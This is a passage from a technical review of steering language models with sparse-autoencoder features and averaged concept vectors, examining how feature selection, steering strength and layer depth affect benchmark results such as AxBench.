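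In another ablation, Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether the new labels or the choice of features improved steering. They gave the selected features their original Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random features labelled the same way. The selected features still steered better, so at least part of the gain came from the choice of features.

Jørgensen and Hansen could not use this method to steer the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs. The results show that Gemma's dictionaries contain some good directions, but this may not hold for other models.

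### Whether the topics were easier

The tags describe common, concrete topics such as dinosaurs, China and Formula 1. AxBench includes many vaguer concepts, which are harder to insert in an answer and to recognise there. Prompting scored higher on the tags, as every method should if their topics are easier.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier topics can't explain the whole improvement. Of the three ratings in AxBench, only the concept rating depends on the label. SAE steering scored well below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia labels, but with the new labels, most of the gap closed. If easier topics had helped both methods equally, the gap should have stayed the same.

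This reply is weaker than it looks because the concept rating is capped at 2. Suppose prompting averages 1.5 and SAE steering 0.5, and easier topics would add one point to each method's rating if there were no cap. Prompting can rise only to 2, while SAE steering rises to 1.5, so the gap halves even though the topics favour neither method. Prompting also stays ahead on the overall score, which includes relevance and fluency.

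The selection method also discards difficult concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the tags that match a feature well, whereas AxBench's SAE-A has to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list. SAE-A may have gained nothing from labelled examples for this reason, or because it ranks features by their highest activation in a text, so a feature for one telltale word can rank as high as one for the whole topic. The Stack Exchange method requires a feature to be active on more than 5 percent of a post's tokens.

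Like SAE-A, an operator with a particular concept in mind can't switch to another topic when the dictionary has no good match, so the Stack Exchange results are too optimistic for this operator.

The comparison also lacks scores for DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the new topics, because Jørgensen and Hansen took their scores for these methods from AxBench. Researchers who have thousands of tagged posts for selecting SAE features can use the same posts to compute averaged vectors. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by one of AxBench's creators, argues more broadly that SAE research tends to end up using supervision, even though SAEs are promoted mainly for not needing it.

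### Using an SAE to improve an averaged vector

Labelled examples can also help combine the two approaches. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to reduce the influence of irrelevant differences between the two sets of texts used to compute an averaged vector.

They find the $k$ features that best separate texts with the concept from texts without it, and multiply those features' activations by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100. They decode the result, add back the original reconstruction error, and compute DiffMean from the altered activations. Since the decoder is linear, the new vector is

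$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \big(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}\big)\, d_j.$$

Here $v$ is the original DiffMean vector, and $\bar f_j^{+}$ and $\bar f_j^{-}$ are feature $j$'s average activations with and without the concept. The method keeps all the noise in $v$ and adds a weighted sum of decoder directions large enough to outweigh it. With $m$ near 100, steering with $v'$ is close to steering with many SAE features at once.

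Zhao and colleagues tested this on six concepts, including sycophancy, corrigibility and positive product reviews, with 50 prompts for each. They also applied it to linear probes. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers with the desired behaviour, averaged over the six concepts.

| Model and layer | Probe | Probe with SAE | DiffMean | DiffMean with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
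| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 9.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

For DiffMean, the improvement is 20 successful answers out of 300 in Llama, but only three in Gemma. Zhao and colleagues tried up to 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ per concept in Llama and 10 in Gemma. Unless they used separate prompts to choose among these, some of the gain comes from picking a combination that scored well by chance.

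They also amplified features outside the top $k$ to test whether the choice of features mattered. This generally made steering worse, though sometimes it did no harm. Both layers are about 80 percent of the way through their models, where averaged vectors did poorly in AxBench. The Llama result suggests that selected features can recover some of the loss there, but without results from a middle layer, we can't tell whether they help more at that depth than in the middle.

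### Gains at the middle and later layers

Only the Stack Exchange study tests better feature selection at both a middle and a late layer. Its results suggest that Gemma 2 9B's dictionaries have usable directions for popular topics at both depths, and that AxBench's choice of features missed many of them. This supports the view that poor selection lowers SAE scores throughout the network, but does not establish that the loss is equal at both depths, especially since the tuning favoured layer 32.

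It is also uncertain how much selecting better features narrows the gap with DiffMean. DiffMean's lead in AxBench is much larger at the middle layer than at the later one, so equal gains for SAE features at both layers would close a smaller share of the gap at the middle layer. Such gains might be enough for SAE features to overtake DiffMean at both layers, but only if DiffMean's scores rose less on the easier topics.

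## Steering strength and the size of activations across layers

Even with a well-chosen direction, steering fails if the added vector is too short to change the text or so long that the text becomes incoherent. The right length depends on the layer because activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, which makes an added vector of fixed length relatively weaker. If a study adds vectors of the same length at every layer, some of the apparent effect of depth may come from this difference in relative strength.

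### Relative strength

A simple measure of the dose is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \alpha w \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert h \rVert} \quad \text{when } w \text{ has length one.}$$

The ratio $\rho$ of the added vector's length to the activation's length matters because each block rescales the stream and so responds mainly to the activation's direction. If the steering direction $w$ is at right angles to the activation $h$, the addition turns the activation by $\arctan\rho$. After rescaling to length one, the original activation contributes $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ and the steering direction contributes $\rho/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the original part keeps 99.5 percent of its size. With $\rho = 10$, it keeps 10 percent, and later blocks receive little besides the steering vector.

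In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical length of an activation grows roughly linearly with depth and is close to the layer number. Using that approximation, a vector of length 5 has these effects:

| Layer | Length of activation | Relative strength | Activation turns by | Length needed for $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 45° | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.33 | 18° | 7.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.2 | 11° | 12.5 |

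The same vector is as long as the activation at layer 5 and a fifth as long at layer 25.

The residual stream also grows after an early vector is added. If no block removes it, a vector of length 5 added at layer 5 still has length 5 at layer 25, where it makes up about as much of the activation as a vector of the same length added there. The two vectors therefore have similar direct effects on the output. The early vector has an extra effect because the layers in between also respond to it, and it is much larger relative to the activations in the early layers. Comparing layers at equal vector lengths favours early layers if steering is too weak, and late layers if it is too strong.

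### How activation lengths change

The length of Llama's residual stream grows fivefold between layers 5 and 25. If every block wrote a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of blocks, or by a factor of only about 2.2. Later blocks must therefore write longer vectors, or vectors that partly point the same way.

Lieberum and colleagues report that activation sizes in Gemma 2 differ by orders of magnitude, but their comparison includes attention and MLP outputs, so the residual stream alone may vary less. They trained their SAEs on rescaled activations, then converted the SAEs back to the model's original units but kept the decoder columns at length one. A steering strength of 50 therefore adds a vector of length 50 at every layer, whatever the length of the activations there.

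Activation lengths also vary between tokens at the same layer. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they left out the tokens that introduce the user's message, partly because the activations there are much longer. Adding the same vector at every position changes those activations less, relative to their length, than it changes the others.

Relative strength can understate a push when activations share a large constant offset. If the squared length of the mean activation is nine times the variance, a typical activation differs from the mean by only about 32 percent of its own length. A push with $\rho = 0.3$ is then about as large as that difference. The same $\rho$ can therefore be a larger push at one layer than at another, relative to how much the activations vary.

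### The strength rule in AxBench

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues test 14 steering lengths for each concept, which they set by multiplying a reference activation by factors between 0.2 and 5. For DiffMean and the other directions built from labelled texts, the reference is the largest activation in the texts used to test concept detection, about 70 per concept. For SAE features, it is the largest activation recorded on Neuronpedia.

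This rule adjusts for the length of activations. DiffMean's activation on a token is the dot product $h \cdot w = \lVert h \rVert \cos(h, w)$. If every activation at a later layer were three times as long and pointed the same way, the reference and the added vector would also triple, so the relative strength would stay the same.

The rule doesn't adjust for how closely activations align with the direction. Let $h^*$ be the activation with the largest dot product. A factor $F$ then gives an ordinary token a relative strength of

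$$\rho = F\,\cos(h^*, w)\,\frac{\lVert h^* \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

If the two activations are equally long and the cosine is 0.5, the 14 factors cover relative strengths from 0.1 to 2.5. If the cosine is 0.1, they cover only 0.02 to 0.5. The same factor can therefore produce a relative strength five times as large for one concept, method or layer as for another.

An SAE feature can also have a large recorded activation when its decoder direction makes up little of the residual stream, because activations come from the encoder, whose rows don't have a fixed length.

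The factors differed between methods in an example from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the model was asked to explain natural selection while being steered toward the concept of positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The SAE feature produced an acceptable answer at a factor of 4, and ReFT-r1, the direction trained for steering, produced one at a factor of 1. At 0.2, ReFT-r1 failed to bring in the concept, and at 1.2 it produced fluent prose about picnics and sunshine that no longer explained natural selection. A third method, which trains a vector without fixing its length, produced gibberish at only 0.2. For that method, doubling the vector's length also doubles the reference activation, so the change to the model's activations becomes four times as large.

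### What choosing the best factor repairs

Wu and colleagues choose the best factor separately for each concept and method, so differences in the reference activation need not matter. If one method's reference is twice as large as another's, half the factor gives the same steering strength. Choosing factors this way compensates for the difference only if the grid includes a factor that gives a good strength and that factor is selected.

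Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference affected the results for SAE features by replacing Neuronpedia's maximum with one computed from the same texts as for the other methods. The average score over the four layers fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Using a different source for the SAE reference therefore doesn't explain why SAE features trail DiffMean.

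The best factor is harder to find when a vector rarely succeeds, because the selection uses only five answers per factor. A vector that succeeds on half of all requests at its best factor has a 3 percent chance of failing on all five. If it succeeds on 15 percent, that chance is 44 percent, and when all five fail, the best factor looks no better than a useless one. The published scores come from five other requests, so a lucky result during selection doesn't inflate them. But a badly chosen factor lowers them, and this should happen more often at the later layers, where DiffMean and SAE features rarely succeed.

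### Concept scores at earlier and later layers

Wu and colleagues found that as the steering factor increases, the concept score rises and then falls at the earlier layers, but keeps rising through most of the range at the later layers. The score for relevance to the request falls steadily at every layer as the factor increases.

The curves may differ because the same steering factors give smaller pushes relative to the activations at later layers, so the grid ends before the concept score starts to fall. Another possible reason is that a late-layer vector mainly promotes the concept's own words. A stronger push then produces more of those words, and the judge for this score ignores grammar and coherence. An excessive push at an early layer disrupts many more layers of processing, and the output may no longer resemble the concept. The repeated "hair" from a layer-22 feature, described earlier,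 fits the second explanation, but steering at layer 8 also produced repetition, of the word "school", so repetition alone doesn't distinguish early layers from late ones.

If the grid stopped too soon, larger factors should raise the overall scores at the later layers. The closest test is the clamping experiment, in which Wu and colleagues set SAE features to up to 100 times their largest recorded activation. At layer 31 of the 9B model, clamping still scored slightly below addition, so the much wider range didn't help.

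Clamping isn't a clean test of larger additions, though. Wu and colleagues found it odd that small clamping values had similar effects to large ones. A possible cause is that their formula subtracts the feature's raw dot product with the activation, before any threshold is applied. If the dot product is −50 on a token where the feature is off, clamping to zero adds 50 units of the decoder direction. This explanation applies only if their code follows the formula literally.

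### Why DiffMean weakens at later layers

Wu and colleagues report DiffMean's decline but don't explain it. The simplest possible explanation is that fewer layers remain after the later steering layer to turn the added direction into suitable words. In the 2B model, 15 layers remain after the earlier AxBench layer and five after the later one. In the 9B model, 21 remain after the earlier layer and 10 after the later one.

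ReFT-r1 provides a partial check, because it adds a vector at the same layers and also gets worse. If DiffMean had lost the same proportion of its score as ReFT-r1, it would have fallen to 0.239 in the 2B model and 0.205 in the 9B model. It actually fell to 0.178 and 0.158. By this estimate, the decline common to both methods accounts for about half of DiffMean's drop in the 2B model and 70 percent in the 9B model.

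These shares are probably too high. Even a poor direction scores about 0.13 on the benchmark, and that part of the score can't decline much. If we subtract the score of LAT (the weak direction from the earlier comparison) from both methods' scores at each layer, the shared part drops to about a third in the 2B model and half in the 9B model. A shared decline also need not come from having fewer layers left. ReFT-r1 detects concepts less well at layer 31 than at layer 20 (an AUROC of 0.869 compared with 0.966), so its training may have found worse directions there.

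The rest of the decline is specific to DiffMean, and the explanations for it are conjecture. One possible explanation, raised earlier, is that an average taken at a late layer blends the next-word predictions of many texts. Wu and colleagues average over tokens throughout each text, so the blend would include predictions of punctuation and common words unrelated to the concept. These predictions needn't harm detection, which only requires the average to separate two sets of texts, but steering adds every part of the average to the output.

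The labelled texts could also introduce a difference in genre. Wu and colleagues assign each concept to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and write its positive examples for requests in that genre. The negative examples come from all three genres, in a ratio of 70 to 15 to 15. A DiffMean vector for a programming concept therefore includes some of the general difference between code and prose. If that difference makes up more of the activation at later layers, the concept makes up less of a fixed-length vector. The AxBench scores don't separate this effect from the blending of predictions.

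A third possibility is that the steering strength was unsuitable. At the later layers, the concept score is still rising at the largest factor tested, 5, so some DiffMean vectors may need a larger one. But relevance is already falling, and a larger factor would reduce it further. We can't resolve this from the experiment with a different reference activation, because it covered only SAE features and kept the same 14 factors.

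### Loss of general ability

Strong steering can damage abilities unrelated to the steered concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a refusal feature after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They found the feature among those active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped it to 10 or 12 and added back the SAE's reconstruction error, so the damage can't come from information the SAE failed to reconstruct.

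The table shows refusal rates on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes jailbreak attempts. It also shows accuracy on two standard tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and GSM8K, the school-level word problems mentioned earlier.

| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
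| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increases refusals of harmful prompts by about 5 percentage points and lowers the MMLU score by another 23 points. The model answered test questions incorrectly rather than refusing them, and on MMLU it developed a strong bias toward option C.

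The damage also occurs with features other than refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a philosophy feature in the same model, accuracy could fall even further, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a refusal feature lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 59.1 percent. By contrast, a system prompt instructing Phi-3 Mini to consider safety lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1 point, although it raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 69.5 percent.

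O'Brien and colleagues chose the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini because their SAE had a far lower training loss there. They didn't compare steering at other layers, so these experiments don't show whether the damage depends on depth.

### The narrow range of useful strengths

The best strength can also differ between prompts. One SAE feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B activates on mentions of the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77. When the model is steered with this feature and asked who it is, it describes itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8, but produces meaningless repetition at 11. When it is asked for business ideas, steering has no obvious effect at 8, and the model mentions the tower at 11.

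The activations have a length of about 15, so steering strengths of 8 and 11 are about 0.5 and 0.7 times that length. They are also 1.7 and 2.3 times the feature's largest recorded activation, a range in which the AxBench grid has only two factors, 1.8 and 2.0. In a sweep over 50 prompts, the best average strength was also about half the activation's length. Much weaker steering had no visible effect, and much stronger steering produced strings of the letter E.

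Changing the sampling settings can widen the range of useful steering strengths. In the Eiffel Tower case, making the sampling less random and penalising repeated tokens made the answers more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. Wu and colleagues left out repetition penalties because ordinary users don't usually apply them. Some steering directions may therefore score lower in their tests because of repetition that a different sampling rule would have prevented.

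### Predicting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether an operator could identify which features steer more cleanly before steering with them. The test covered 300 features in each of four models, including features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction with a coefficient of 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, then measured stability and spread. Stability is the average cosine between the change in the output scores on one passage and the average change over all passages. Spread is the number of features at a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05.

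Duan then predicted both from properties of the feature that require no steering, such as how close its decoder direction is to others and how strongly it promotes tokens directly. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on features that the predictor had not seen:

| Model | Stability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
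| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The predictions were weakest for Gemma. When Duan ignored the direction of changes and counted opposite ones as consistent, the correlation for stability in Gemma dropped to 0.03. In a further test, the 25 Gemma features predicted to be cleanest had about 4 percent less spread, relative to the size of their effect, than the 25 predicted to be messiest, but they were no more stable when direction was ignored.

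A coefficient of 1 is also small. In that test on Gemma, it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of only about 0.001, where zero means the two distributions are identical. In Llama, the same coefficient adds a larger vector for some features than for others, because the SAE's decoder columns differ in length. Longer columns had larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

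Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2 small. Features predicted to be clean had more stable effects at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their advantage in spread was clear at 0.5 and 1 but not statistically significant at 2, so a feature that looks clean at low strength may not stay clean at the strength needed to change the text.

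## Experiments that hold the layer or the concept fixed

Steering results can differ between two layers for several reasons, because several things change at once from one layer to another. Two kinds of experiment can help separate these reasons. One compares different SAEs at the same layer to isolate the effect of the dictionary. The other steers toward the same concept at many layers, which isolates the effect of position as long as the vector represents the concept equally well at each layer.

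Suppose that a law feature from layer 10's dictionary scores 0.30 when an operator adds it at layer 10, and that its counterpart from layer 20 scores 0.15 at layer 20. An ordinary comparison of layers stops at these two numbers. Adding each vector at the other layer gives two more:

| If the difference comes from | Layer-10 vector added at layer 20 | Layer-20 vector added at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
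| the vector alone | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| the position alone | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Real results would probably fall in between. Both extra scores could also be low, because a model may represent the concept of law along different directions at the two layers. Each vector would then work only at the layer it came from.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* made part of this comparison for the Gemma 2 9B feature described in the introduction. For that feature, the vector mattered much more than the position. Larger experiments have varied only the vector or only the position.

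### Ninety SAEs at fixed layers

The largest experiment that changes the SAE but keeps the layer fixed is in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, which trained 30 SAEs on each of three models, using five architectures at six sparsity levels, with L0 from about 50 to 820. The architectures are ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and the gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is on separately from how strongly. Each SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on about 500 million tokens, an eighth of the amount used for Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries.

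The researchers used one layer per model, about halfway through: layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. However, the Gemma 2 2B SAEs may come from layer 20, well past the middle, because the example features for that model have identifiers beginning with 20, and that prefix is the layer number in the other two models' lists.

The experiment tests whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. A language model scores each feature's interpretability by describing the feature from 15 short passages, then predicting which of 14 new passages activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so for a rare feature, predicting that no passage activates it is already correct for about 71 percent of the passages. The steering score follows AxBench but uses six steering strengths instead of 14. The experiment uses 100 features per SAE.

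To compare the two scores, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. $\tau$ was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820, though each of these groups has only 15 SAEs.

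The correlation may be weak partly because the steering scores were low. They averaged 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 in the three models, and in AxBench even a poor direction scores about 0.13.

Vague labels may weaken it further. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is labeled "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions" and has a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of zero. Another is labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" and has an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Almost any fluent answer mentions an action or a process, so the second feature could score well even if it had little effect on the output.

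### Selecting features by the change in confidence

The researchers suspected that features with little effect on the output were hiding a stronger link. They therefore selected features by the change in token confidence. In the version they used, confidence depends only on the probability $p_{\max}$ of the most likely next token:

$$C = -\log p_{\max}, \qquad \Delta C = C_{\text{steered}} - C_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

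Despite the name, a lower $C$ means a more confident model. If amplifying a feature tenfold raises the top probability after the prompt "From my experience," from 0.2 to 0.6, $C$ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, so $\Delta C$ is −1.10.

For each SAE, the researchers ranked the features by $\Delta C$ and formed sets from both ends of the ranking, such as the top one to five features or the top 1 to 20 percent. They measured how well each set steered and kept the best. The average scores were:

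| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These scores imply that selection by confidence improves on selection by output score by about 30 percent on average. Compared with no selection, selection by confidence raised scores by an average of 127.6 percent, and selection by output score raised them by 75.1 percent. The 52.52 percent that the paper reports, quoted in an earlier section, is the difference between these two percentages.

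Keeping the best set after seeing the steering scores also inflates the result. Suppose one feature in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0.05, for an average of 0.145. Picking two features at random and keeping the better one raises the average to 0.23. The researchers compared sets of the same size when they tested the output score, but they had no control that ranked features at random and then kept the best set. Some of the gain is probably real, but we can't tell how much.

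After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reported −0.069, but that was the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, which tends to be smaller for SAEs that already steered well.

The researchers conclude that a feature's interpretability doesn't predict how well it steers. Noise could produce the same drop, because a score based on a handful of selected features is much less stable than an average over 100. A more direct test, which supports their conclusion better, steered with only the most interpretable tenth of the features. This lowered the average score by 35 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 19 percent in Gemma 2 9B, and raised it by 10 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. The decreases may also have another explanation,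 which is that precise labels are harder to satisfy than vague ones.

### Reconstruction quality at a fixed layer

Across the 90 SAEs, those that reconstructed activations better tended to steer slightly worse, so high reconstruction error was not a sign of bad steering directions. Steering had a rank correlation of −0.195 with explained variance and −0.243 with a measure of how well the model preserves its predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Both correlations are distinguishable from zero.

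Sparsity, rather than reconstruction itself, could explain why SAEs that reconstruct better steer worse. SAEs with more active features per token reconstruct better, and the researchers did not repeat the calculation at a fixed L0. Either way, the result does not support the idea that lowering the reconstruction error improves steering. It is consistent with Jørgensen and Hansen's ablation at layers 17 and 32, in which sparsity made little difference.

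### Training features to predict the next layer

All 90 SAEs learned to reconstruct activations. A different training target might produce better steering directions at the same layers. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features at each layer to predict which features will be active at the next. The training has two phases:

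1. A small network encodes the activation entering layer $t$, keeps the 64 largest features and decodes them into a prediction of the activation entering layer $t+1$. It trains on the squared error of that prediction. At the last layer, it trains instead to match the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Training then continues with only 32 features per token, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. The prediction from layer $t$ goes through the next layer's encoder, which no longer changes. This gives a predicted list of feature activations $\hat z^{(t+1)}$, while the real activation gives the list $z^{(t+1)}$. The loss is $\lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$.

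The last layer learns from the output, and each earlier layer learns from the one after it, so features that matter for the output should influence training at every layer. End-to-end SAEs also train for the output, but training them requires backpropagating through the language model. On GPT-2 Large, training took 3.2 hours with the new method and 8.4 with end-to-end SAEs.

The second phase adds training, which could improve the features by itself. To check this, Kaneko and colleagues trained two versions from the same first-phase network in GPT-2 Large, with the same number of updates and the same sparsity. One version kept predicting the next activation (the dense target), and the other predicted the next layer's feature activations (the sparse target).

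| | Dense target | Sparse target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a feature's links that go to its five strongest successors | 31.4% | 54.5% |
| FVU of the predicted activation | 0.137 | 0.142 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0.068 | 0.046 |

The links here are products of one layer's decoder directions and the next layer's encoder rows. With the sparse target, each feature connects to fewer features in the next layer, and the model's output stays closer to the original even though the predicted activation is slightly less accurate. But this control did not test steering, so it can't show that the sparse target, rather than the extra training, improves steering.

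Kaneko and colleagues compared steering across methods. For sentiment, they subtracted the average feature activations on negative sentences from those on positive ones, and added a multiple of the result to the feature activations at every layer. They set the multiple separately for each method so that steering changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 per token. A classifier judged 50-token continuations. The sentiment score is the average change in the probability of "positive" when steering in either direction. The truthfulness score is the rise in accuracy on 163 multiple-choice questions.

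| GPT-2 Large | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.352 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| Sparse-to-sparse features | 0.197 | 0.498 |

The sparse-to-sparse features shifted sentiment 35 percent more than the ordinary SAE's features. Every method steered at all layers and changed the output by the same amount, so neither the choice of layer nor stronger steering explains the difference. The training target also mattered more than the activation function, since replacing TopK with JumpReLU in the ordinary SAE lowered its sentiment score only from 0.162 to 0.155. The sparse-to-sparse method scored 0.155 with only the first phase of training, but that version lacks both the extra training and the sparse target.

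The intervention replaces the model's activations at every layer, which disturbs the model even without steering. Perplexity rose by 6.8 percent with the sparse-to-sparse features and by 11.8 percent with a transcoder, a similar network trained only to predict dense activations. Kaneko and colleagues measured each method's effect from its own disturbed starting point. This keeps the initial disturbance out of the measured effect, but the steering still acts on models damaged to different degrees. And because the intervention changes every layer at once, we can't tell from the result at which depths the better features help.

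### Following one concept through the layers

Labelled examples can be used to follow a concept across layers without an SAE. Mayne and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a corrigibility vector averaged from such examples and found that steering worked best at layer 14. Steering can therefore depend strongly on depth even when SAE quality plays no part. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of layer position, because the averaged vector may represent corrigibility better at some layers than at others.

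Following an SAE feature across layers requires matching it to features in other layers' dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) pair all the features of two adjacent layers in Gemma 2 to minimize the total squared distance between the paired weights. They first multiply each decoder direction by its feature's JumpReLU threshold. The thresholds grow with the activations, so this restores the difference in scale between layers, and it improved the matches.

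To check the matches, Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions of paired features. Almost none of the early-layer pairs matched in meaning, and the share that matched began to rise only after layer 10. They suspect that the early SAEs differ too much in L0, or that early features mix several meanings and have poor descriptions. Researchers can therefore use matching to trace concepts through the second half of the network but not yet through the first, where SAE steering also seems weakest.

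Laptev and colleagues trace where a feature comes from by taking its decoder direction and finding the most similar direction in each of three other dictionaries, which cover the previous layer's residual stream, the current attention output and the current MLP output. A close match only in the residual stream suggests that the feature carried over from the previous layer, while one only in the MLP output suggests that the MLP created it. Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph, which shows the earlier features it came from.

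The links between a feature and its matched predecessors were tested by removing a predecessor and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match in the previous residual stream switched it off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. The links therefore reflect, at least in part, how the model computes the feature, and not just similarity between vectors.

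Laptev and colleagues then used the flow graphs to steer at several layers at once, amplifying or suppressing all the features linked to a theme. Spreading the intervention over successive layers allowed smaller adjustments and kept the text coherent. When they suppressed a theme at one layer at a time, the effect differed between layers, so matched features do act differently at different depths. The reason is unclear, because switching a feature off can remove only what its encoder detects. A layer whose feature misses half of the relevant tokens will look weak even if its decoder direction is good.

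*Key Path Identification* instead amplified matched features. These may have steered more weakly at layers other than 28 because the matches there represent the concept less closely.

Kaneko and colleagues paired 50 features from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large with their strongest successors and had a language model judge whether the descriptions in each pair referred to the same concept. The model judged that they did for 72 percent of sparse-to-sparse features and 48 percent of end-to-end ones. If each link held independently with a probability of 72 percent, a chain of five links would keep its concept throughout less than a fifth of the time. They also followed some features over several layers, including one for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" from layer 14 to layer 17, but they did not steer with these features one layer at a time.

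### How much of the variation comes from the dictionary

Changing the SAE at a fixed layer can shift steering scores about as much as changing the layer did in AxBench. In the 90-SAE experiment, the best and worst architectures differed by 0.025 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.062 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.061 in Gemma 2 9B, before any feature selection. Between the two AxBench layers, the SAE score fell by 0.026 in the 2B model and 0.051 in the 9B model. A difference between the SAEs at the two layers could therefore account for AxBench's entire decline in SAE scores.

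The differences between architectures may not be caused by the architectures themselves. Each of the 90 SAEs has its own set of 100 concepts, so the architectures were also tested on different concepts. If individual concept scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance alone would spread the five architecture averages over about 0.03, which is more than the whole difference in the 2B model. AxBench also used one architecture throughout, so its dictionaries probably differ less from layer to layer than these do.

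DiffMean's decline and the corrigibility peak need an explanation other than the dictionaries, while the result for the single feature from layer 28 suggests that the dictionaries cause the difference between layers. These results are compatible, because one direction can keep its effect across a range of layers while averages computed at different layers vary in quality. But nobody has repeated the single-feature test on a large set of features, so we don't know how typical the layer 28 feature is.

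No published experiment varies the dictionary at several depths while steering towards the same concepts. The 90 SAEs cover one depth per model, sparse-to-sparse steering acts on all layers together, and the matching studies use one set of SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 has most of the SAEs needed for this test. Researchers would have to choose the concepts in advance, find the best feature for each in every dictionary, and add every vector at every depth tested, with a strength proportional to the activation norm there. Including DiffMean vectors from each depth would also show whether these vectors lose their effect because of the depth they come from or the depth where they are added.
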